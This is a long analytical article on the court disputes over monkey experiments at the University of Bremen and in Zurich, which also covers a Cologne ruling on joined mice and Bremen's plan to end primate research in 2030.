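The judges may set aside the usual test for an interim order if they cannot clarify the facts in time and the applicant faces serious harm that a later victory could not repair. They derive this exception from the guarantee of effective judicial protection in Article 19(4) of the Basic Law. In these cases they weigh the consequences of each possible decision turning out to be wrong, as the court did in 2008. The Federal Constitutional Court uses the same method for its own interim orders.

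| | Kreiter later wins the main case | Kreiter later loses the main case |
|---|---|---|
| Order granted | The monkeys have borne a burden that nobody can undo, but the law allowed it | The monkeys have borne a burden that nobody can undo, and the law did not allow it |
| Order refused | Research has lost recording sites, data, staff and funding for good, although the law allowed the work | Research has suffered the same losses, but the law did not allow the work |

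The judges compare the top right and bottom left cells, because those are the two cases where the interim decision turns out to be wrong. The other two cells also contain permanent losses, but the final judgment would justify them.

In 2023 the authority argued that stopping the experiments until a decision would do little harm. It said that after decades of research an important finding was unlikely in those months, and that the experiments already included regular breaks. In April 2024 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen replied that what a stop would destroy mattered, whether or not a discovery was due. It said the monkeys would get worse at their tasks and need a long time to recover their skills. Without regular recordings, the tissue would change until the recording sites were useless, and surgery could seldom repair them. Kreiter would then lose the animal and the work already done with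 it, and would need a new animal.

Wrongly refusing a permit could also harm animals. If Kreiter won after a long break in the experiments, replacement monkeys would have to undergo the operations that the first group had already had. He and the university also argued in 2021 that ending the experiments abruptly would put needless strain on the animals.

On the other side, the judges considered the burden on the monkeys while the order lasted. They noted that most of the animals had already had the head operations, so that part of the suffering was over. They also relied on the appeal court's 2012 finding that the burden was moderate at most, because the authority had produced no reliable evidence for a higher grade. The appeal court had decided the case even though the permit period was over, to clarify the law for Kreiter's future applications. An authority that wanted to depart from that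 result therefore had to show what had changed.

### Why the sixteen monkeys but not the ten new ones

Kreiter's application covered the monkeys already in use (17 in 2024 and 16 by 2026) and ten new ones. The reasons based on losing skills, recording sites and measurements did not apply to the new monkeys, which did not have any of these yet.

At a hearing in 2024, Kreiter said that some of his monkeys were old and would soon have to leave the experiment because of age-related illness. He added that replacements were not always easy to get and that new monkeys need six to twelve months to settle in and train. The judges therefore granted part of his request. He could buy, house and train new animals and examine them without surgery, but he could not operate on them to prepare them for the experiments. The judges expected the authority to decide his objection before the training was over.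 They said they drew the line at surgery with Article 20a in mind, because invasive procedures burden the animals most.

Kreiter objected that this did not serve the animals, since monkeys might go through training for nothing if he lost. The judges answered that every interim order carries the risk that a later judgment will make the preparations worthless. The work on the existing monkeys depended on the outcome in the same way.

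The authority did not reject the objection until 21 May 2025, 13 months after the order and later than the timetable had assumed. A monkey that had begun training at once would already have been ready. The judges had told Kreiter in 2024 that he could ask for a change if the authority took unreasonably long. In March 2026 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen kept the ban on surgery because he had presented nothing new on the point.

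The limit protects the ten new monkeys from the drilling, the implants and their after-effects. It does little for the existing monkeys, which still work for liquid with their heads fixed. It also does not rule out operations on them, including any that had not yet had an implant. If the main case takes years, the limit will affect the research more, because the existing monkeys will drop out and Kreiter will have no others to record from.

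### Should missing evidence stop the experiments?

Ärzte gegen Tierversuche called the ban on new operations a minimum of damage limitation. Its main criticism of the March 2026 order concerned how the court handled doubt. Silke Strittmatter, a biologist at the association, argued that if the court lacks a scientific basis for judging the suffering and the benefit, it must not conclude that the experiments may continue, because the Basic Law protects animals as well as research. The association's earlier position paper on the Bremen experiments made the same demand of the permit procedure, arguing that it must first settle whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

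The argument has a good basis in the statute, which makes ethical justifiability a condition for a permit. If nobody knows whether the condition is met, one would expect the applicant to wait, as applicants for other permits, such as building permits, usually do.

The association is not a party to the case, so the judges have not answered it directly, but their reasons address its argument. They counted animal protection as a constitutional interest, but said that Article 20a binds officials and judges only within the limits of the law, and that reconciling animal protection with basic rights is mainly parliament's task. In support, they cited a 2019 ruling on the killing of day-old male chicks, in which the Federal Administrative Court found that hatcheries' economic interest no longer justified the practice but still allowed it for a transitional period.

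The stronger part of the reply is that the health authority controls the evidence, because it decides when to rule on an application, which experts to hire and what to ask them. If missing evidence were enough to stop the work, an authority could end a research programme by ruling late or by commissioning poor reports. The judges suspected deliberate delay in 2021, and in 2024 they pointed out that the authority alone determined how long the objection procedure lasted.

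A rule that holds a badly prepared file against the authority works well when the authority bears the loss, as in a dispute over money. Here, though, when the state loses a case because of the authority's mistakes, the monkeys, who had no part in them, spend more months in the experiment. The evidence has also been lacking for a long time. The judges gave this as their reason for balancing the consequences in 2008, 2010, 2024 and 2026.

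A further difficulty is how the judges assess the harm if they grant the order and Kreiter then loses. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), a press release on the March order, states that the court could not grade the burden on the animals higher than moderate on the available evidence. The order calls the burden at least moderate, so moderate is the only grade that fits both. The press release also explains why the association understood the court to mean "at most moderate". The judges therefore weighed a moderate burden against the damage to the research.

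If Kreiter loses the main case, however, the reason will probably be that the monkeys suffer more than the evidence now shows, or that the research is worth less. When the judges weigh the mistake of letting him continue, they should therefore count the level of suffering that would make him lose. By counting it as moderate, they let the monkeys bear the doubt twice, once when they leave the merits open and again when they compare the mistakes. The judges could reply that they need evidence before they can count a severe burden, since otherwise an opponent could stop any laboratory by alleging one. But they could still have given the possibility some weight, since they said themselves that the main case might produce a different severity grade. Doctors Against Animal Experiments (the association's own English name) drew attention to that remark after the 2024 order.

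### A doubt about how much

Lawyers elsewhere have tried to state the problem more exactly. In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978, John Leubsdorf proposed that a judge who must decide before the facts are clear should choose the course with the smallest expected irreparable loss of rights. The American judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in 1986, in a dispute between two companies that sold medical supplies. Applied to Bremen, a court should let the work continue if

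p × L > (1 − p) × S

where p is the probability that Kreiter wins the main case, L is the permanent loss to research if the court wrongly stops him, and S is the permanent harm to the monkeys if it wrongly lets him continue.

Suppose the loss from wrongly stopping the work, L, is 10 and the loss from wrongly letting it continue, S, is 6. Both numbers are invented, and no real unit covers both losses. If the researcher has an even chance of winning, the expected loss is 5 from stopping and 3 from continuing, so the work should continue. If his chance is only one in four, the expected loss is 2.5 from stopping and 4.5 from continuing, so the work should stop. If his chance is even but the monkeys suffer severely, so that S is 12, the expected loss is 5 from stopping and 6 from continuing, and the work should again stop.

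The Bremen judges cannot estimate p, Kreiter's chance of winning, so they compare L with S directly, which has the same effect as setting p at one half. That is reasonable when they know nothing about the outcome. The severity grade matters so much in the formula because a higher grade both raises S and lowers p, since severe suffering makes it harder for Kreiter to win. A mistake about the grade therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

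Philosophers have written more about whether an animal can suffer than about how much it does. Jonathan Birch argued in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) that where animals face serious harm, a lack of full certainty about their sentience is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Nobody in Bremen doubts that macaques can suffer, so his principle does not directly fit the dispute. The idea behind it can still apply to doubt about how much they suffer. It would support measures that spare the animals a lot of harm and hinder the research little, such as the ban on operating on the ten new monkeys. Whether it would support stopping all the work is less clear, because the loss to the research would be great.

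In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein pointed out that when there are risks on all sides, a rule against taking any serious risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. The association's demand avoids this problem only if the harm to the monkeys counts for more than the harm to the research. Many people would agree that it does, but this value judgment needs its own defence, which the lack of evidence does not provide.

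### The wait in Zurich

The two Zurich researchers also had to wait for the courts, from February 2007 to October 2009, but they could not do their experiments in the meantime. Their institute, like Kreiter, had years of approved primate projects behind it, so it could also have lost trained staff and continuity in its data during an interruption. In the canton of Zurich, however, an appeal normally suspends the decision it challenges, so a permit holder usually cannot use the permit until the appeal is settled. Swiss courts can also order provisional measures, so the law did not rule out an arrangement like the one in Bremen. Still, the rules usually protect animals from a disputed experiment while the case lasts.

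The Zurich researchers bore the doubt about severity in the judgments too, since the courts accepted grade 3 although the specialists disagreed. If the Zurich permits had been found lawful, the researchers would have lost three years needlessly. In Bremen, a final judgment against Kreiter would mean that the monkeys had spent years in unlawful experiments.

### If the doubt remains at the end

German courts try to avoid interim orders that give applicants what they could get only by winning the main case. The Bremen orders come close to doing that. Kreiter applied for a five-year permit from December 2023, and 27 of the 60 months had passed by the order of 2 March 2026. Apart from the surgery on new monkeys, he had been able to do most of what he had asked for. That order runs for up to five months after the judgment in the main case, so losing would not necessarily stop his work at once.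 Presumably the judges wanted to give him time to seek protection from the higher court.

In the main case, the judges cannot decide by weighing the consequences and must clarify the facts themselves. If important facts remain unclear, the general rule is that the party whose claim depends on them loses. On a simple reading that would be Kreiter, because he is asking for a permit and the conditions for it would remain unproven. He could argue that the permit requirement restricts a basic right that has no limitation clause, so the state must prove the facts that justify a refusal.

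The judges did not have to choose between these readings to decide on an interim order. The 2021 reform may have strengthened the first, because a plausible account of a project's value is no longer enough. An applicant who cannot establish that value may now lose even if nobody proves him wrong.

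## What became of the research in Zurich and Bremen

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court stopped two experiments in October 2009, but research on macaques remained legal in Zurich, and less than five years later the canton approved another project. In Bremen, the courts have allowed Kreiter's work to continue since 2008, but his university now plans to end primate research when he retires.

### Zurich after the rulings

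Maise (2009) quoted Kevan Martin, one of the two researchers who had lost, in *Affenversuche definitiv verboten* ("Monkey experiments definitively banned"), an article in the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger. Martin called the outcome a catastrophe for the Institute of Neuroinformatics and said it no longer had any primate experiments. It would go on using birds, rats, mice and cats.

The departure of a third researcher, Hansjörg Scherberger, contributed to this alongside the two rulings. He had worked with rhesus monkeys on prostheses that patients could control by thought. Nobody had challenged his project, but in September 2009 he accepted a post in Göttingen and took the project with him.

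In June 2010 Lorenz Schmid, a member of the cantonal parliament, claimed that Zurich had lost at least three fields of world-class research because of the animal experimentation commission's appeals. The cantonal government replied in *Anfrage (Kantonale Tierversuchskommission)* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2010) that the canton had renewed Scherberger's permit for another three years shortly before he decided to leave, so he could have carried on. Martin and his colleague Daniel Kiper were still in Zurich, continuing the circuits project with cats and rodents under a valid permit.

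The renewed permit is good evidence that the authorities had not banned primate research, even in practice. The government also said there was no ban, because the Supreme Court had ruled on only two experiments and officials still had to weigh each new application separately.

Schmid still had a point. He wrote that Scherberger saw no future for his research in Zurich. A three-year permit offers little security to someone planning a decade of work, and the commission could have appealed against the next one. But the offer from Göttingen may have appealed to Scherberger for other reasons, and one departure cannot show how much the legal risk mattered.

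In its answer, the government also admitted that the federal rules for weighing an experiment set out in detail how to grade the animal's burden but describe the human interest only in very general terms. The cantonal judges had noticed this in 2008 and indirectly invited scientists to draw up a scale of their own. The two universities complained that the authorities undervalued basic research, but in February 2009 they conceded that they had not solved the problem of how to value it, and promised a detailed plan for that spring. The government was still waiting for the plan in September 2010.

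### The second attempt in Zurich

In April 2014 two researchers applied for permission to record nerve cell activity in the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the application. The prefrontal cortex is probably involved in decision-making, working memory and the control of thought. The researchers hoped to learn how groups of nerve cells there behave when the right decision depends on the context, and to find clues for treating psychiatric disorders.

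The monkeys would work for drops of liquid with their heads fixed, as in the learning experiment, but the researchers would record with newly developed arrays of many electrodes. The researchers planned to use two monkeys, with a third in reserve, instead of four.

This time the commission voted seven to four that the canton could approve the project, and the veterinary office granted a permit with conditions on 22 July 2014. Three commission members used their right to appeal. The cantonal government dismissed their appeal in December 2015, and they went to the administrative court.

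Zürcher Tierschutz (2015), an animal protection organisation, called the government's decision a misjudgement that virtually overturned the 2009 ruling. It argued that the new method was very similar to the old one and the burden on the monkeys just as severe, with only a vague hope of helping people with mental illness. A new permit cannot overturn a ruling on a different experiment, but the comparison is still awkward for the canton because the Supreme Court had based its decision largely on the monkeys' closeness to humans, which had not changed.

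The Zurich cantonal administrative court dismissed the challenge on 5 April 2017, so the permit stood (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2017, VB.2016.00048). The three members had argued that the law protected animals more strongly than in 2009 because the new Animal Welfare Act and its ordinance were now in force. The judges answered that the Act had not generally given animals more weight when harm is weighed against benefit, although they treated its provisions on dignity as a separate question.

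The members also wanted independent experts to assess the facts, the animals' dignity and the weighing of interests, but the judges refused. Dignity and the legal side of the weighing were questions of law, which no expert may decide for a court. The judges considered the facts clear enough from the files and doubted that anyone was qualified to judge all of them together. Both sides had submitted reports, which the court would assess on their merits.

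The judges followed the Supreme Court's 2009 rule that an authority may depart from the commission's opinion only for good reasons, and held that a dissenting minority's right to appeal does not weaken that opinion. The rule had worked against the researchers in 2009, but now it favoured them. However, the judges declined to give the commission's opinion extra weight on every point, because it had voted point by point on a detailed list of criteria, sometimes without prior discussion, and the minutes did not always contain a complete or consistent explanation.

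The three members also complained that researchers dominated the commission. Animal protection organisations nominate three of its eleven members, and the two universities had jointly proposed seven of the other eight. The judges found the universities very strongly represented, but held that this was lawful because cantonal law guarantees them appropriate representation without setting an upper limit. Four members voted against the project, so at least one of them was not nominated by the animal protection organisations.

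The judges also found that the Health Directorate, not the cantonal government, should have heard the appeal. They let the government's decision stand because nobody had objected and the case had already lasted three years. The case probably went no further, since the Supreme Court had held in 2009 that the right to appeal under cantonal law does not extend to the federal level.

The 2017 judgment allowed the Zurich experiment to go ahead, but it is not evidence that the experiment took place. The canton evidently expected it to, because in March 2015 it approved 60,000 francs to plan changes to the monkeys' outdoor enclosure, a project it expected to cost about 500,000 francs. The judgment does show that researchers in Zurich can get a permit for invasive work on macaques, and that three commission members can delay it for years.

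### Bremen after the order of March 2026

The order of 2 March 2026 let Kreiter continue his research but not operate on new monkeys. *Gericht*, a Volksstimme report on the decision, noted that the parties could appeal to the Higher Administrative Court. It also stated that Kreiter could no longer carry out invasive procedures, but that limit applies only to new animals.

The opponents still had hopes for the main case and the federal parliament. Ärzte gegen Tierversuche's press release on the order, *Gericht erlaubt vorläufig Fortsetzung grausamer Affenversuche an der Uni Bremen* (2026), called for a fundamental reassessment in the main case. The association had also joined PETA Deutschland in petitioning parliament to end experiments on monkeys. More than 40,000 people signed the petition, which secured a hearing before the petitions committee, but parliament had not decided on it by March.

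Later in the year, taz and Der Spiegel covered the planned end of the research. Neither the taz article nor the Head Topics digest of the Spiegel report mentioned an appeal, a new permit or a judgment in the main case (5 K 1669/25). The interim order presumably still governed the work then, because Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026) had tied the order's end to that judgment.

### Did Kreiter win every case?

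The taz counts at least eight court cases and writes that the judges confirmed in all of them that the right to research takes priority. This is close to the truth as a tally of results, because no court has ever ordered Kreiter to stop, but in several of the decisions he got less than he asked for.

| Decision | What Kreiter won | What he did not get |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Permission to continue for the time being | More than 28 macaques |
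| May 2010 | The authority's refusal annulled | The permit itself |
| December 2012 | A ruling that the refusal was unlawful | A permit he could still use, since the period had passed |
| February 2022 | Permission to continue | Permission beyond 30 November 2022 |
| April 2024 and March 2026 | Permission to continue with the existing monkeys | Surgery on new monkeys |

The court described the results of 2024 and 2026 as mostly successful, for example in a press release (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2024). His university's own applications, in the proceedings of 2008 and 2022, failed.

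The Bremen judges treat research and animal protection as equal in rank, so neither takes priority over the other. Kreiter won repeatedly in large part because the authority brought poor evidence to court. A better-prepared authority might do better, and a case from Cologne shows that German judges will rule against a researcher when they find the burden on the animals severe.

### The Cologne ruling on joined mice

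A professor at the University of Bonn who was researching a malaria vaccine wanted to sew pairs of living mice together at the flank to join their blood circulations, a procedure called parabiosis. After eight weeks she would separate the animals and dissect them. According to the public radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova, the method can help to show whether immune cells circulating in the blood protect the body from an infection, or whether the cells have to be anchored in a tissue or organ.

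The professor graded the burden as moderate. The state authority in North Rhine-Westphalia approved the experiment but soon withdrew the permit as obviously unlawful, and she sued. The Cologne Administrative Court dismissed her claim on 26 August 2026. According to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Professorin will Mäuse aneinander nähen*, the judges found the burden on the mice "at least severe" and held that she had submitted no documents that could justify it. They also found that the authority should have consulted the animal experimentation commission before granting the permit, but had not.

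The university regarded the withdrawal as interference with the freedom of research. It pointed out that malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them children, and that the application had weighed in detail the burden on the animals against the knowledge to be gained. The research had a much more direct link to patients than Kreiter's, but the permit was still withdrawn.

The authority had withdrawn a permit rather than refused one, but the effect was the same, and the case shows how important the severity grade is. An applicant who grades an experiment as moderate justifies only a moderate burden on the animals. If a court then finds the burden severe, that justification is insufficient, however good the purpose. Kreiter also grades his experiments as moderate, so he would run the same risk if the judges in the main case reached a higher grade. His position would be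 somewhat better, because an expert has already called his research outstanding and he has argued for its importance for years.

The Bremen authority has been unable to prove that the macaque experiments warrant a severe grade. Parabiosis, by contrast, had already drawn independent criticism. According to *Mäuse aneinandernähen* (2026), a press release on the ruling by Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, the authority in Lower Saxony approved such experiments at the Hannover Medical School in 2005, and the school stopped them early in 2006 on the advice of an expert panel. When the school applied again in 2007, the authority refused, mainly because the panel considered the burden on the animals too high.

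The ruling is a limited precedent. It came from a court of first instance, and the professor could still seek leave to appeal. The failure to consult the commission made the permit faulty regardless of how much the mice would have suffered. The judges also did not have to decide how to add up moderate burdens over several years, which is the main difficulty in Bremen. But the ruling shows that freedom of research does not guarantee German scientists a permit, and that a court may back an authority against a university even in a field of obvious medical importance.

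### The planned end in 2030

At the end of November 2026 the public learned that Bremen's primate research would end, though no court had ordered it. Holger Fricke, a member of the state parliament, had asked what the university planned after Kreiter's retirement in spring 2030. The science senator, Henrike Müller of the Greens, reported to the parliament's science committee that primate research was no longer planned. Head Topics gives the date as 31 March 2030.

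The university confirmed this to the taz and said it was normal to choose a new focus when a professor leaves after many years. The faculty and the university's leadership had only begun to discuss what the new professor should work on.

This route avoids the obstacle that has repeatedly defeated the health authority, which is that refusing a permit interferes with the basic right of a scientist who is already doing the research. Nobody has a right to have a vacant professorship devoted to macaques, and in this case the university agrees with the government. If the plan holds, Bremen will reach the goal its parliament set in 2007 about 22 years later than parliament intended.

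The plan does not change the Animal Welfare Act, so a later professor in Bremen could still apply for a permit. Müller is not the permit authority, so her answer does not guarantee that Kreiter can work until he retires. She wrote that the research would end with the professorship "or" with the date on the project's official permit. Kreiter had applied for a five-year permit starting in December 2023. That permit would expire at the end of November 2028, 16 months before the professorship ends, and he would need another permit for the remaining time. If he lost the main case, the work would end earlier.

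A fixed end date could influence that case. The health authority already argued in 2025 that Kreiter was unlikely to achieve significant results before he retired. No successor in Bremen will take over the trained animals or the half-finished recordings, so the judges may think less would be lost by stopping the work as 2030 approaches. But a researcher with only a few years left also has no time to rebuild after an interruption.

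The announcement doesn't show that the experiments never had the immense benefit researchers claimed for them, although Ärzte gegen Tierversuche read it that way. Universities give up subjects for many reasons, including money, fashion and a wish to avoid conflict, and this one had faced the dispute for almost 30 years. The taz reports that opponents threatened Kreiter's family.

### What happens to the sixteen monkeys

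Nobody has decided what will happen to the 16 macaques in the laboratory. According to the taz, they would once have been put down as a matter of course. The current German ordinance on laboratory animals requires a vet to examine them and decide whether they can go on living without severe suffering.

The recording cylinders in the monkeys' skulls make them hard to place in a sanctuary, because the cylinders need cleaning every day and nobody plans to remove them. A sanctuary would need staff who could do this for years, for animals used to a laboratory. Kreiter's method also involves killing a monkey at the end, so some of the 16 may die before the vet decides. Any new monkeys he has bought since April 2024 should be easier to place, because the court has barred him from operating on them.

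Philipp Bruck, the Greens' spokesman on animal rights, asked for a plan to give the surviving monkeys a dignified home. Silke Strittmatter of Ärzte gegen Tierversuche wants the university to end the experiments immediately and start preparing places in a sanctuary now. Her two demands are compatible, though the taz finds that they aren't. If the experiments stopped now, the monkeys would need somewhere to go immediately, and three years' notice is a reason to start looking early.
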